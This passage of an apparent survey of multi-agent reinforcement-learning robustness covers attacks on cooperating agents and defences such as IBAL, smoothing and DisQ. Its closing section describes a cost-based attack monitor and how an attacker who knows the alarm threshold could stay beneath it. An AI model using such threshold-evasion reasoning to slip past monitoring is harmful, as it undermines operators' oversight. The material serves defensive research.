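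$$I(\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}, \mathbf{a}_{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \tau) = I(\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{a}_{G_1}, \tau) + I(\mathbf{a}_{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \tau)$$

Here $\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}$ stands for the first group's next observations, $\mathbf{a}$ for actions and $\tau$ for the history. The first term on the right measures how much the first group's observations depend on what the second group does. The second measures how closely the two groups' actions are related.

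The attack reduces each term separately and needs no estimate of reward. It finds the observation entries that carry the most information about the other group and sets them to zero. On the map 3m, which has three marines, this erases 10 of the 30 inputs of a marine cut off from the other two. The attack also replaces some of the first group's actions with those least connected to the second group's actions. In the battles that Lee and colleagues examined, the erased entries described the other group's units, and the replacement actions made the attacked units retreat.

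The defence, IBAL, trains a team under these attacks. At the start of each episode, the algorithm splits the team at random, with at most half the agents in the first group. It makes the action attack more frequent once the team wins at least 80 per cent of its games. Lee and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed attacker of this kind is in effect solving another Dec-POMDP, whose transitions include the attacker's changes. Ordinary training methods therefore still apply.

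They compared IBAL with undefended QMIX and seven other defences, including WALL. The next table gives the percentage win rates of five of these nine teams, averaged here over the same six maps. "One-step" is a gradient attack on observations.

| Team trained against | No attack | One-step | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (QMIX) | 97 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
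| One-step | 97 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| EGA (ROMANCE) | 98 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 98 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 99 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

A defence can work against the attack it was trained on but offer little protection against another. The team trained on one-step attacks won 97 per cent of its games under that attack, but under EGA it did little better than a team with no defence. WALL withstood every older attack but won only 14 per cent of its games under EGA. IBAL had the most even results, although WALL did better against Wolfpack on four of the six maps.

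The last column mixes the effect of the objective with that of the budget. In the tests, the interaction-breaking attack erased observations throughout the battle, and it also replaced about one action per step on average when the attacked group had its maximum size. The Wolfpack attack of 2025 could act in only four or eight steps per battle on most maps. A fair comparison would let both attacks alter the same number of actions, and let either both or neither alter observations.

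One test disables a unit instead of using either method's own attack. Averaged over the six maps, QMIX won 25 per cent of these games, WALL 38 and IBAL 80. This is good evidence that IBAL's benefit extends beyond its own attack. But the test resembles IBAL's training, in which units often retreat out of their teammates' sight. On 3m, when all marines started with 20 per cent less health, IBAL won 1.7 per cent of its games, the same as QMIX.

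IBAL also worked with MAPPO. On 8m, the interaction-breaking attack cut an undefended MAPPO team's win rate from 98.5 to 4.7 per cent. A MAPPO team with IBAL won 98.3 per cent of its games without the attack and 95.0 per cent under it.

Results for the same attack can differ between studies by more than many defences improve them. Undefended QMIX won 10 per cent of its games under the Wolfpack attack on MMM in the 2025 study and 30 per cent in the 2026 study, although researchers from the same group ran both. The spread across training runs was 14 percentage points in the 2025 study and 22 in the 2026 study.

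### Combining adversarial training with smoothing

Ahmed's defence for path-finding robots, which all use the same policy, combines attacks during training with two penalties on sudden changes in behaviour. The algorithm replaces 30 per cent of the training observations with attacked ones. One penalty grows with the largest change in action probabilities found within the attack budget, and the other with the change caused by random noise. The attacks come from a frozen copy of the undefended policy, because the policy being trained collapsed into nearly fixed behaviour in early trials where the attacker changed along with it.

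The stronger version then adds *randomised smoothing*. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an observation many times and picks the action that the policy chooses most often. If that action has probability $p_A$, it provably stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.92$, this radius is 0.14. Ahmed's algorithm adds a small penalty whenever the estimated radius falls below a target.

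The table gives the share of robots, in per cent, that reached their goals. The middle column is an average over 21 attack settings, which include gradient attacks and several kinds of sensor noise:

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
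| Smoothing on recorded episodes | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

The new policy in the last row learned from recordings of the adversarially trained team instead of its own episodes. It soon reached situations that the recordings didn't cover, and it failed even without an attack. Yet it had the largest average certified radius, 0.207, so ranking the policies by certified radius would have put the worst one first.

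The certified radius is also too small to explain the robots' success under attack. The best method's average radius was 0.141, whereas changing all 75 entries of an observation by 0.20 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.73, about 12 times as long. The guarantee also applies only to a policy that averages over noise at every decision. Ahmed deployed the ordinary version because averaging reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent.

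Adversarial training clearly helped, but the additional benefit of smoothing is less certain. The smoothed policies also received 50,000 extra training steps, a larger share of attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore, and Ahmed did not test a policy with these changes but without the smoothing penalty. The three smoothed versions reached 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 per cent under the worst attack, but all came from the same adversarially trained policy. The tests covered only four robots on a small grid.

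### Failures without an attacker

An attack test doesn't measure how often a team fails on its own. For this purpose, Gross and colleagues developed DisQ, a method that picks promising starting positions for a test by comparing the agents' expectations. If agents share a reward, they should expect roughly the same future reward. DisQ therefore adds up the differences between every pair of agents:

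$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a)\Big|$$

The tester runs an episode only if $D$ exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of 25 trial episodes. Computing $D$ requires the agents' value networks but no simulation, so the tester can skip the other starting positions with little computation.

An episode counts as a failure if its total reward is in the lowest 5 per cent for that team under random starting positions, so even an excellent team has failures. A low reward also doesn't prove that coordination was at fault, since one agent may have acted badly. When two agents with separate networks had to cover two landmarks, they collided in 48 per cent of failed episodes and 22 per cent of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22 and 16 per cent.

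The next table shows the percentage of tested episodes that failed. The genetic search repeatedly modifies the starting positions that produced the lowest rewards.

| Task | Random starts | Random with DisQ | Genetic search | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Two agents and landmarks, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
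| Three agents and landmarks, shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, shared network | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ more than doubled the failure rate in the first task but made both searches worse in the third. In the zombie game, the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, so no method of choosing them could have much effect. DisQ also worked poorly with partly trained teams, whose value estimates were still inaccurate. Even accurate estimates can differ between agents without contradicting each other, because an agent may expect less reward than its teammate if only it can see an obstacle.

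Gross and colleagues also tested whether the gap could serve as an alarm during an episode. In the two-agent landmark task with separate networks, the gap exceeded its threshold at some point in 82 per cent of failed episodes and 38 per cent of the others. Because failures are rare, only about one alarm in eight would have come from an episode that failed. With a shared network, the alarm was useless because the gap exceeded its threshold in 26 per cent of failed episodes and 25 per cent of the others.

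### Monitoring cost as well as reward

An operator who monitors only the team reward will miss attacks like those on the robot hands, which raised the safety cost without lowering the reward. The operator can record the safety cost too, but needs to know what cost to expect for the team's situation, because a high cost may just mean that the situation is difficult.

A critic can supply this. Let $V_C(s)$ be the predicted future safety cost from state $s$ if all agents follow their normal policies, and let $c_t$ be the cost observed at time $t$. The error in the prediction at each step is

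$$e_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 2. One step later nothing has gone wrong yet, but the prediction has risen to 5. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the error is about 3, and the operator gets a warning before any violation occurs. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t e_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t c_t - V_C(s_0),$$

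provided that the prediction at the end is zero. The sum is the observed cost minus the cost predicted at the start. If the critic is accurate, its average is zero in normal operation and equals the extra cost under attack.

The critic must predict the cost of *normal* behaviour. A critic that takes the attacked actions as input would also predict the extra cost, so the prediction error would disappear. The monitor also needs the true state, for example from separate voltage meters, because false readings could cause errors in the monitor as well as the agents.

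Predicted and actual rewards must be on the same scale to be compared. Gross and colleagues describe an episode in which the agents predicted a reward of about −40 and received a total of −83. The predictions discount future rewards but the episode total doesn't, so part of this difference would exist even if the predictions were perfect.

How quickly such a monitor could detect an attack depends on how much the cost normally varies. In the robot-hand task of Zhu and colleagues, the MAPPO-Lag team normally had a cost of zero, so any violation would stand out. The MACPO team's cost averaged 66 and varied by about 30 between episodes, so an attack that raised it to 97 would be hard to recognise in one episode. Over nine episodes, the uncertainty in the average would fall to about 10, a third of the increase caused by the attack.

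This is a mathematical argument, and an operator would have to test the monitor against attacks before relying on it. Those tests should include an attacker who knows the alarm threshold. By keeping the sum of the errors below the threshold, the attacker can raise the discounted cost above the prediction by no more than the threshold in one episode. But the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation, so an attacker would have far more room against the MACPO team than against the MAPPO-Lag team.
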